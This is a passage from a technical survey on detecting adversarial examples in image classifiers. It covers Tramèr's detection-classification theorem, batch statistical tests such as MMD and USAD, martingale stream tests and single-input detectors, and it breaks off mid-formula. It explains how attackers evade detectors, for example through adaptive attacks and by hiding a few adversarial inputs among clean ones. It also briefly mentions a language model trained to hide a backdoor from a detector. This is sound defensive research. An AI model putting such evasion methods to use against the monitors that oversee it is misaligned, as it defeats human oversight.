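By 2021 researchers had broken many published detectors, but they had to build a new attack for each one. Tramèr (2022) found a way to judge a detector's results without attacking it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, he proved that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2. Researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors, so they can judge a detector's claimed robustness by whether the classifier it implies is believable.

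Tramèr illustrates this with two made-up defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Defence B can also reject inputs, and has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier trained without extra data at the time reached about 79% at 4/255, so most researchers would doubt the claim for A. The claim for B is harder to judge, because detection seems easier than classification. By the theorem, the two claims are equivalent except for computing time.

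### The theorem and its proof

Let f(x) be either a label or ⊥, which stands for rejection, and let y be the correct label. The theorem uses three error rates:

- The risk R(f) is the share of clean inputs with f(x) ≠ y. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error.
- The robust risk at distance ε, for a classifier that can't reject, is the share of inputs x for which some x̂ within ε of x gets a wrong label.
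- The robust risk with detection at distance ε is the share of inputs for which f(x) ≠ y, or for which some x̂ within ε gets a wrong label and is not rejected.

Suppose a detector has risk α and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. The new classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
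3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

The theorem states that this classifier has risk at most α, and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2.

For the proof, take a clean input x on which the detector is robust at distance ε, and any x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, it gives the label y, because x̂ is also within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Whatever input x′ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

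d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within the distance at which the detector is robust, and its label is y. The classifier can therefore fail only on inputs where the detector fails, a share of at most β. On clean inputs, it returns the detector's label whenever there is one, so its risk is at most α.

With ε = 8/255, the detector either labels a picture "cat" or rejects it if the picture lies within a circle of radius 8 around a clean photograph of a cat. An attacker moves the photograph by at most 4, and the classifier searches a circle of radius 4 around the result. This smaller circle lies entirely inside the larger one and contains the original photograph. If the attacker raises a pixel value from 100 to 104, for example, the search covers 100 to 108, all within 8 of the original.

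The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. If a code can detect any pattern of up to n errors, any two valid messages must differ in more than n places, so a receiver can correct up to n/2 errors by choosing the nearest valid message.

The factor of two reflects a real advantage of detectors. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST digit into the same uniform grey square. No classifier can label that square correctly for all ten digits, but a detector can reject it. At 0.25 the attacker can no longer do this, because black pixels stay at or below 0.25 and white ones at or above 0.75.

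### The converse

Tramèr also proves that a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector for distance ε. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of it. The detector's risk and its robust risk with detection are then both at most β.

If the classifier is robust on x at distance ε/2, it gives every input within ε/2 of x the label y, so the detector accepts x. For any x̂ within ε of x, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels that point y. If the detector accepts x̂, every input within ε/2 of x̂ has the same label as the halfway point, so x̂ also has the label y.

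This proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, which always exists for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but it can fail when distance is measured as the number of changed pixels. For example, if two pictures differ in three pixels, no picture is within 1.5 changes of both.

Turning a detector into a classifier does not reduce clean accuracy. But turning a classifier into a detector gives a clean accuracy only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, a classifier with 94% clean and 74% robust accuracy would give a detector that rejects about a fifth of clean pictures.

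The converse is also easier to put into practice. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) replaced the exhaustive check with PGD, which looked for a change of label within 2/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 44.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without rejection, and 63.4% with rejection under an attack that also tried to avoid rejection. But when the paper compared several attacks on an adversarially trained model with rejection, robust accuracy was only 45.8% under the same kind of attack. The benefit could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 19 points. Chen and colleagues measured a benefit of about seven points with a similar check.

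Some defences come with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can succeed, so a weak attack can't inflate their results. Tramèr compared the best of these on CIFAR-10. A classifier by Zhang and colleagues had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The detector was therefore within two percentage points of the classifier at twice the perturbation budget.

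### The cost of the search

The classifier from the first theorem takes too much computation to run as described. Even if pixel values are whole numbers, a search within 4/255 has up to nine choices for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, or up to about 10^2,931 pictures. Tramèr leaves open whether an efficient construction exists but thinks this approach is unlikely to produce one.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that robust detectors are impossible. It shows that a robust detector would imply a robust classifier, but a slow one that may not be usable. Because the classifier would be slow, we also can't use the theorem to extend proofs that learning a robust classifier takes too much computation to detectors.

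A defender could still try the search with gradient steps. The search needn't be exhaustive, because any accepted input within ε/2 is enough. If it finds an accepted input with the wrong label, that input is an adversarial example against the detector and disproves the detector's claimed robustness on that picture. If it finds nothing, the defender learns little, because the search may have missed an accepted input.

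### Why the amount of training data matters

The construction uses the trained detector unchanged and adds computation only when classifying an input, so the new classifier needs no more training examples than the detector did. The reduction therefore preserves sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error rate.

This matters because it would be surprising to get a robust classifier from the usual training data by adding computation at test time. The mere existence of a robust classifier would not be surprising, since people easily recognise slightly altered pictures. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. Schmidt and colleagues had proved in 2018, for an artificial task with Gaussian classes, that robustness requires more data however much computation is available. They also found that adversarial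 training could reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures, so the difficulty lay in extending that robustness to new ones.

Later results complicate this argument. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on real CIFAR-10 pictures mixed with 300 million pictures from generative models, and it outperformed the previous best by about three points. Computation in effect supplied the additional data, but it was used in training, whereas the classifier in the theorem gets more computation only at test time.

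Preserving sample complexity also means that limits on classifiers apply to detectors. If no classifier trained on a given amount of data can have a robust risk below β at distance ε, no detector trained on the same data can do so at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 in its example of this, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Many papers report a detector's errors separately, so he combined them into a lower bound:

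robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean inputs).

The bound is conservative because an image that causes two kinds of error counts twice. He left out papers that report only an AUC, which doesn't give such a bound.

Raghuram and colleagues, for example, built a CIFAR-10 detector for a network that misclassified 5% of clean pictures. With a false-positive rate of up to 20%, the detector missed at most 19% of the examples from an adaptive attack with an ℓ2 budget of 4. By the theorem, these figures imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of 1 − (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.05) = 56% at an ℓ2 distance of 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance.

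The same method's results on MNIST were even less plausible. Raghuram and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 change of 8.9, much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could usually substitute a real picture of another digit, so the attack in the original tests had clearly missed easy solutions.

The table gives the audit's CIFAR-10 results.

| Detector | Budget for the detector | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
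|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | ℓ2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Log-odds test | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis score | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

Across all three datasets, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best available. The margin was sometimes small. On ImageNet, a detector by Yu and colleagues implied 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier. But on MNIST, LID implied 99%, compared with 72% for the best classifier.

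These results arose mainly because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treats their detection rates as estimates of the worst case, which the original papers didn't always claim. The audit is therefore best read as evidence that those rates are far from the worst case. Attacks had already confirmed this for several of the detectors, including two that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017.

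Passing the audit is no evidence of robustness. The log-odds test was one of only two detectors to pass, with an implied 66% against 79%, yet Tramèr and colleagues had already cut its detection rate to 0%. It passed because Roth and colleagues had tested it against an attack they had designed with knowledge of the defence, which lowered their reported figures to a believable level.

### The comparison with today's classifiers

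Robust classifiers have improved since the audit. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, from the 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which scores 93.68% on clean pictures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists this model as first. On the same leaderboard, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the best model from 2021 has 66.56%.

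The leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has reported. One variant of the top model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that variant. The accuracy of a k-WTA DenseNet-121 fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack and one more run of AutoPGD.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63% at 8/255, for a randomised model without adversarial training. That figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard because it comes from AutoAttack's version for randomised defences, which has no gradient-free attack.

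RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 leaderboard for 4/255. The leading model at 8/255 has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images, so its robust accuracy at 4/255 must lie between the two. A detector with 90% at 8/255, like the made-up Defence B, is therefore less clearly implausible than it was in 2022.

The comparison still holds for the three ℓ∞ detectors in the table that failed the audit:

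- The Mahalanobis score implies 81% at 10/255, and the detector of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma implies 80% at 13/255. No listed model exceeds 73.71% even at 8/255, and larger budgets can only lower that.
- Ma and Liu's detector implies 96% at 2/255. No model on the list classifies more than 95.23% of pictures correctly even without an attack.

The ℓ2 results are harder to update because current comparisons on CIFAR-10, such as *VanillaBench* (2026), use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the detectors in the table imply classifiers at distances of 0.85 to 2.

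Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that at 8/255 it will level off near 90%, however much data and computation go into training. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled their model. Assuming that people would get the rest right, they estimated human accuracy at about 90% too, because some attacked pictures no longer showed the original object clearly. Three viewers from the research team are a small sample, but if their estimate is right, a detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier that does better than people at 8/255.

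### Where the theorem applies

The proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, which can change the pixels in one small area by any amount, don't fit this requirement. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Two small patches in opposite corners combine into a change that isn't a small patch, so the proof can't assume that two changes of size ε/2 make a change of size at most ε.

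The detector must also give a separate decision on each input, because the classifier has to query it at nearby points. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to batch tests, which give one answer for many inputs. It also doesn't cover methods that retrain on the inputs they are about to classify, because changing one input can change the detector. Palumbo and colleagues combined such retraining with rejection and reached 73.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. This was below the 79% for classifiers at 4/255, which they took as a sign that their evaluation was reliable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that limit for their method.

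Tramèr notes that the theorem extends to detectors that make random choices. It also covers recent detectors trained against attacks if they judge inputs one at a time.

### Attackers with limited computation

Robust risk counts every adversarial example, even one that no attacker could find. A detector might therefore be safe in practice without meeting the theorem's conditions.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a learning task where this happens. Every input carries a short digital signature and the public key needed to check it. The detector rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input needs a new signature, which is infeasible to forge without the private key. The attacker can't swap in a different public key either, because the key is stored using an error-correcting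 code, so replacing it takes more changes than the attacker may make. With unlimited computation, the attacker could try every possible signature until one matched.

The theorem's construction breaks down here. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier's unlimited search might find an altered input with a forged signature, which no realistic attacker could produce, and return that input's wrong label. So a detector can be secure against every realistic attacker without implying a robust classifier.

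Garg and colleagues also built a task in which the attacker's limited computation almost completely protects a classifier that can't reject any inputs, so the advantage doesn't depend on detection. They leave open whether anything similar is possible for ordinary image classification, where pictures don't come with signatures. The detectors described so far give little reason for hope, since ordinary gradient attacks beat most of them with modest computation. A defender who relies on this argument would have to show that finding adversarial examples is computationally hard, and the failure of a few attacks doesn't show that.

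A later paper, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), limits the defender's computation as well as the attacker's. It proves that defending by detection and defending by answering correctly are still equivalent for classification. The equivalence fails for some generative tasks, where an input can have many correct answers.

A later version of this work, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), proved that every learnable classification task has either a defence with computing resources of about S that withstands every attacker with resources well below √S, or an attack with resources of about S that fools every defence with resources well below √S, or both. The attacker sends a batch of inputs, which needn't be small changes to real ones, and the defence may flag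 suspicious inputs.

Even where the defence exists, the gap is very large. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ operations to train their best model on 500 million samples. That is at least two trillion operations per sample, including ten PGD steps. As a rough comparison, an attacker limited to the square root of 10²¹ operations, about 30 billion, couldn't complete even one PGD step on the model.

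## Tests on batches of inputs, 2021 to 2026

Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out a robust test on a whole batch. In a batch test, the defender keeps a reference set of clean pictures, collects incoming queries into a batch, and tests whether the two sets come from the same distribution. Grosse and colleagues tried a batch test in 2017, but it failed against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Newer versions work much better against standard attacks.

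### Maximum mean discrepancy

The usual statistic is still MMD, which is based on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / b² ).

Feinman and colleagues used the same function in their density score, with σ in place of the bandwidth b. If P is the distribution of clean pictures and Q that of the queries, then

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

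where E denotes an average, x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms measure similarity within each group, and the third measures similarity between the groups. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical.

In practice, the defender computes each average over the available pairs, leaving out pairs of an input with itself. The resulting estimate differs from zero by chance even for a clean batch, so the defender needs a threshold.

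### Setting the threshold by shuffling

A permutation test gets the threshold from the data. If the queries are clean, the labels "reference" and "query" are interchangeable. The defender therefore pools all the inputs, repeatedly splits them into groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits, including the original, whose statistic is at least as large as the original's.

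Suppose there are five clean reference pictures and two adversarial queries. The kernel value is 0.8 for two clean pictures or two adversarial ones, and 0.2 for a mixed pair. There are 21 ways to choose two of the seven inputs as the query group.

| Query group | Splits | Similarity within reference group | Similarity within query group | Similarity between groups | MMD² estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
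| Two adversarial (the real split) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| One clean, one adversarial | 10 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| Two clean | 10 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

Only the real split reaches 1.20, so the p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048) and the test rejects the batch at the 0.05 level. With four reference pictures there would be only 15 splits, so the p-value could not fall below 1/15 (about 0.067).

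Larger batches have too many splits to list, so the defender draws some at random. With 100 random splits, the test rejects at the 0.05 level if at most four of them produce a statistic at least as large as the real one. If the queries are clean, the real statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the 101, so the false-positive rate is at most 5/101. This holds for any distribution of pictures, provided the queries and the reference set share it.

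### Using the classifier's features

In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) repeated the failed test on CIFAR-10 and also found that it missed adversarial batches. They identified three problems with the test and fixed each in a new one, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD).

The first problem was that a Gaussian kernel on pixels is a poor measure of how similar two pictures are. SAMMD uses

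k(x, y) = [ (1 − c) · s(x, y) + c ] · q(x, y),

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and c is between 0 and 1. The features differ much more than the pixels between clean and adversarial pictures, because the attack has to change them to change the label. The factor q ensures that MMD is still zero only for identical distributions.

Second, nobody had tuned the kernel for this task. SAMMD uses part of the data to choose c and the two bandwidths to maximise the ratio of MMD² to the standard deviation of its estimate. For large batches, this ratio largely determines the test's power. The test then runs on the rest of the data, so tuning reduces the number of queries tested.

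The third problem was that the ordinary permutation test assumes inputs are independent, but adversarial inputs may depend on one another, for example if an attacker makes four versions of one photograph. Gao and colleagues replaced the test's shuffling with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers that are correlated from one input to the next. When they compared adversarial inputs with other adversarial inputs, the ordinary test rejected too often. A defender compares queries with clean pictures, so dependence probably matters more when the clean queries are related, as frames of a video are.

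With 500 inputs and a budget of 8/255, SAMMD had the highest power of the tests compared on each of six attacks. MMD on LID and Mahalanobis scores flagged clean batches far more often than the allowed 5%.

### Does evading the test weaken the attack?

Gao and colleagues attacked SAMMD with a version of PGD that raised the classifier's loss while lowering the test statistic. The test still detected the examples, and only 61% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD. They concluded that evading the test makes an attack less effective.

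Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, offer a theoretical reason. For a classifier with two classes, they prove that

error on adversarial inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + d(P, Q),

where d is the L¹ divergence, twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of pictures. An attacker who brings Q closer to P to avoid detection therefore lowers this limit on the damage.

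The bound is too loose to support that conclusion in practice. The divergence d can be as large as 2, and once it reaches 1 the bound is consistent with every adversarial input succeeding. A faint pattern that never occurs in clean pictures is enough to bring d to 2. SAMMD doesn't measure d, and an attacker can closely match the distribution of the features while the pixels still differ in ways the test barely detects.

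In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) used an attack that creates many adversarial examples together. It moves the distribution of their activations towards that of clean images at every layer, while pushing each example towards a wrong label. Nearly all the examples still fooled the classifier. SAMMD missed most batches of a few hundred examples. It needed about a thousand test inputs per batch to detect most batches, compared with 50 for standard attacks.

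Three members of the SAMMD team also helped show that two-sample tests in general can be attacked. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that lowers the statistics of several tests at once, and a defence that trains the kernel on such attacks.

### Spread and response to noise

SAMMD also needs fairly large batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *USAD* that its power fell from 91% with 100 adversarial inputs to 59% with 20. They argue that MMD is mainly sensitive to a distribution's centre and less sensitive to its spread. Their test, uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection (USAD), combines two statistics designed to pick up other differences.

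Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features spread in the two groups. With a kernel ℓ on the features φ, the spread of the clean pictures is

V_P = E[ℓ(φ(x), φ(x))] − E[ℓ(φ(x), φ(x′))],

and V_Q is the same quantity for the queries. With a Gaussian kernel, the first term is always 1, so the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between two inputs. The statistic is VD = (V_P − V_Q)². If the average similarity is 0.7 among clean pictures and 0.5 among queries, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and VD is 0.04.

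VD misses some differences that MMD detects. In the permutation example, the average similarity was 0.8 within both groups, so VD would be zero even though the groups were far apart.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares how features respond to noise. The defender makes 200 noisy copies of each input, with a standard deviation of 1/255, and computes the covariance matrix of their features, which records how far the features scatter and in which directions. PCD is the squared MMD between the matrices of the reference pictures and those of the queries. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to lie closer to a decision boundary, where the features should be less stable. The log-odds test also adds noise, but it looks for a shift back to one input's original class, while PCD compares the scatter of the features across a batch.

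In tests on artificial data, increasing the spread of the queries raised the VD statistic from 0.004 to 0.218 while the PCD statistic stayed at 0. Moving the queries towards the decision boundary raised PCD from 0 to 1.64 while VD stayed near 0.003.

To combine them, USAD puts both values in a list T = (VD, PCD) and computes

Tᵀ S⁻¹ T,

where S is the covariance matrix of the two statistics, estimated beforehand by repeatedly comparing clean samples with each other. Dividing by S puts the statistics on a common scale and avoids counting the same evidence twice when they tend to rise together. A permutation test then sets the threshold.

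Zhou and colleagues prove that USAD flags a clean batch with probability at most α, the chosen significance level, for any batch size. This bound requires the queries and the reference set to come from the same distribution, and S to come from data independent of the test. They also prove that the power approaches 1 as both samples grow, as long as the attack changes the spread or the response to noise.

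### Results with small batches

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a budget of 4/255 and α = 0.05. Every query in the batches was adversarial. In the adaptive attack, PGD raised the classifier's loss and lowered the statistic of the test in that row.

| Test | Power against PGD, 10 inputs | Power against PGD, 50 inputs | Power against adaptive attack, 10 inputs | Power against adaptive attack, 50 inputs |
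|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.832 | Not reported | Not reported |
| PCD alone | 0.486 | 1.000 | 0.388 | 0.914 |
| VD alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.186 | 0.614 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.818 | 1.000 |

Against ordinary PGD, VD alone does as well as the full test and takes far less computation, because PCD needs 10,000 passes through the network for 50 queries. But an attacker can suppress VD fairly easily, and combining the statistics helps only against the adaptive attack.

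That attack was probably weak. Zhou and colleagues set their iterative attacks to five steps, whereas Kaya and colleagues used 200. The objective also subtracts the statistic from the classifier's loss without a constant to balance them, although earlier attacks on detectors often depended on finding a good balance. USAD also kept a suspiciously high power of 0.818 with ten inputs, when its two parts, attacked separately, fell to 0.186 and 0.388. The combined statistic may just be harder to reduce with five steps of PGD.

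USAD did much worse against a second adaptive attack, flagging only 44.8% of batches of 50. The attack was Carlini-Wagner with 200 steps per example and an added term for evading the detector. The average ℓ2 change was 0.072, about a twelfth of what a budget of 4/255 allows, so some of the drop may come from the smaller perturbations. But an attacker using the full budget could have changed the inputs far more to evade the test, and this attack also didn't search for the best weight on the evasion term.

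Small perturbations are also hard to detect when the attack is not adaptive. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, VD had a power of 0.794 with 50 inputs against the one-step fast gradient sign method, but only 0.261 against AutoAttack, which changed the spread of the features much less. USAD's power against AutoAttack was 0.298 at 1/255 and 1.000 at 2/255.

Nobody outside the group appears to have published an attack on USAD, which dates from June 2026. The attack of Kaya and colleagues would be an obvious starting point. VD depends only on the distribution of the features, so matching that distribution would bring it close to zero. To control PCD as well, an attacker could match the features of noisy copies, much as Tramèr and colleagues did to defeat the log-odds test.

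### Hiding a few adversarial inputs in a batch

An attacker can also avoid detection by sending fewer adversarial inputs. At 4/255, USAD's power with 50 queries was 0.900 when 60% of the batch was clean, but 0.350 when 80% was clean. VD alone had a power of 0.778 at 80% clean, so the combination that helps against the adaptive attack weakens the test when fewer inputs are adversarial.

Zhou and colleagues explain why dilution is so effective. If a share η of the queries is adversarial, the difference between the two distributions shrinks roughly in proportion to η. The effective sample size needed to detect it grows with 1/η², so halving the adversarial share roughly quadruples the size needed. For n reference pictures and m queries, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m), which can never exceed n. With 100 reference pictures, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 queries raises it only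 from 33 to 91.

They measured this with 100 reference pictures and PGD at 8/255:

| Adversarial share of the batch | USAD's power, 50 queries | USAD's power, 100 queries | USAD's power, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

A larger reference set should help, and clean pictures are usually easy to collect. But an attacker who needs only one success can send one adversarial picture with 49 clean ones. The test flags such a batch 5% of the time, which is the same as its allowed false-alarm rate on clean batches. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the test, and if the defender pools queries from many users, the attacker doesn't need to supply the clean pictures either.

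The test doesn't identify which inputs are adversarial, so rejecting a flagged batch of 50 that contains ten adversarial inputs would also discard 40 clean ones. DDAD avoids this by sending flagged batches through a denoiser, a network trained to remove the perturbations, and passing other batches straight to the classifier. USAD's statistics can be split into a contribution from each query to rank the most suspicious queries, but the guarantee on false alarms doesn't extend to the ranking. A second detector could examine each input in a flagged batch, but Tramèr's theorem applies to that detector.

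Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor that could prompt a service to slow down a suspicious source, turn on a more resource-intensive defence or call in a person. They also suggest using it to check batches of training data from outside suppliers. USAD is better suited to these uses than to stopping a single attack, because the defender can act on the whole batch or source.

A monitor still has to keep false alarms manageable. At α = 0.05, a service that divides a million clean queries into batches of ten could get up to 5,000 false alarms. Lowering α reduces power and requires more random splits, because 100 splits can't give a p-value below 1/101. For a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the test needs at least 9,999 splits.

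### Harmless changes in the data

The permutation test detects any difference that its statistic measures, whether or not an attacker caused it. New cameras, bad weather or a different mix of subjects can change the features. Kaya and colleagues found that an MMD test on features flagged every batch of 100 pictures with artificial snow. If a user uploads only pictures of ships, the features of those pictures may cluster more tightly than those of a varied reference set, which would change VD. Kaya and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by choosing reference pictures with the same mix of predicted classes as the queries.

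Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of a mild change in the clean pictures using CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, PCD flagged 7.8% of these clean batches and VD flagged 9.8%. Both caught every batch of PGD examples at 4/255. When the researchers raised the threshold until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches exceeded it, PCD still caught 99.6% of the PGD batches and VD caught 99.9%.

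So a defender who knows what harmless changes to expect can allow for them and still detect ordinary PGD. But CIFAR-10.1 differs only slightly from CIFAR-10, and the experiment did not include adaptive attacks or diluted batches, where the adversarial signal is weaker. The proven limit on false alarms also no longer holds for a threshold set this way, because it assumes clean queries and reference pictures have the same distribution.

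### Testing a stream with martingales

The operator of a service that receives queries one at a time may not want to wait for a full batch. Each repeat of an ordinary test after a new query would add another chance of a false alarm. An exchangeability martingale controls this risk over the whole stream.

A sequence is exchangeable, in the definition given by *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream* (2012), if reordering it leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent pictures from a single distribution meet this condition, but a stream in which adversarial pictures start to arrive doesn't. A martingale is a sequence of random values in which the expected next value, given the past, equals the current one, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The test bets against exchangeability:

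1. Give each new input a score for how unusual it is. Its p-value is the share of inputs so far, including itself, with a score at least as high, with ties broken at random.
2. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each input by a function of the p-value that averages 1 when p-values are uniform, as they are for an exchangeable sequence. One choice is 2(1 − p), which pays off when p is small.
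3. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20. For an exchangeable sequence, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/20, however long the stream runs.

If five inputs in a row have p = 0.05, each multiplies the stake by 1.9, and it grows from 1 to 24.8. But each clean input typically shrinks the stake by about a quarter. After 20 clean inputs, the stake would typically be near 0.002, and it would then take about 15 adversarial inputs in a row with p = 0.05 to raise the alarm. Restarting the bet from time to time avoids this delay but weakens the guarantee over the whole stream.

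Mixing adversarial inputs with clean ones can hide them from this test too. With this betting function, the stake tends to shrink unless about a third of the inputs have p-values as low as 0.05. With smaller bets, the test can detect a lower share but takes longer. The test also adds adversarial inputs to the pool it compares later inputs with, so they look less unusual as more of them arrive.

Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025), in *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, apply this method to sequences of images. They base the score on embeddings, a network's internal representations of the images, and add information from gradients and LID to make it more sensitive. They report that the method efficiently detects examples from the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. These are standard attacks on the classifier, so the result doesn't establish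 how well the martingale would detect examples from an attacker who keeps the scores normal. High-confidence adversarial examples had already evaded a detector based on LID.

A service might also run one martingale per user so that other users' clean queries don't dilute an attack. Boström (2025), in *Testing Exchangeability for Multiple Sequences of P-values*, points out that raising an alarm whenever any of several sequences looks suspicious makes false alarms more likely. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm probability by the number of sequences. With 1,000 users, the stake would have to reach 20,000 instead of 20, which takes 16 adversarial inputs in a row at p = 0.05 instead of five.

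## Detectors of single inputs under direct attack, 2021 to 2026

A defender can't use a batch test to decide whether to trust a single picture, so researchers have continued to build detectors that test inputs one at a time. Their results depend heavily on whether the attack targets the detector as well as the classifier. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) directly attacked four detectors of familiar kinds on CIFAR-10. At a 5% false-positive rate, each detector flagged less than 1% of the adversarial examples.

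### Comparing an input with trusted pictures

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, wanted to flag outputs that a network produces through unusual internal processing, even if the outputs look normal. They mainly studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network and later activates with a trigger in the input. They also tried the method on adversarial examples. It has three steps:

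1. Move the trained weights by small random steps that stay close to the starting point. The image experiments used 2,000 steps.
2. At each step, compute the loss on the test picture and on a set of trusted clean pictures, using the original network's predictions as labels.
3. Correlate the test picture's losses with those of the trusted pictures. A low correlation is suspicious.

The network probably uses the same parts, such as those that respond to wings, to classify two clean pictures of aeroplanes. A change in the weights should therefore affect its loss on both pictures similarly.

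On an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the test's AUC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for the gradient-free Square Attack and 0.880 for the fast gradient sign method. These figures are for an offline version of the test, which needs all the test pictures at once. It places all the pictures on a map based on the correlations between them, then measures each one's distance from its ten nearest trusted pictures. Lyons Keenan and colleagues think the offline version benefits partly from similarities among the anomalous pictures, so a single adversarial picture may be harder to detect.

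All four attacks target only the classifier, and the paper reports no attacks on the detector. The closest experiment used a language model trained to hide a backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. That detector had an AUC of 0.660, compared with 1.000 for functional attribution. But the training penalised only the Mahalanobis score, so the experiment doesn't test an attacker who targets functional attribution.

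The paper's theoretical argument doesn't cover such an attacker either. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use weight changes that hardly affect clean predictions, because it must leave the network's performance on clean inputs intact. But an adversarial example requires no change to the weights.

Their mathematics does suggest how a direct attack might work. For small changes in the weights, the covariance between the losses on two pictures x and x′ is approximately

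∇ℓ(x)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x′),

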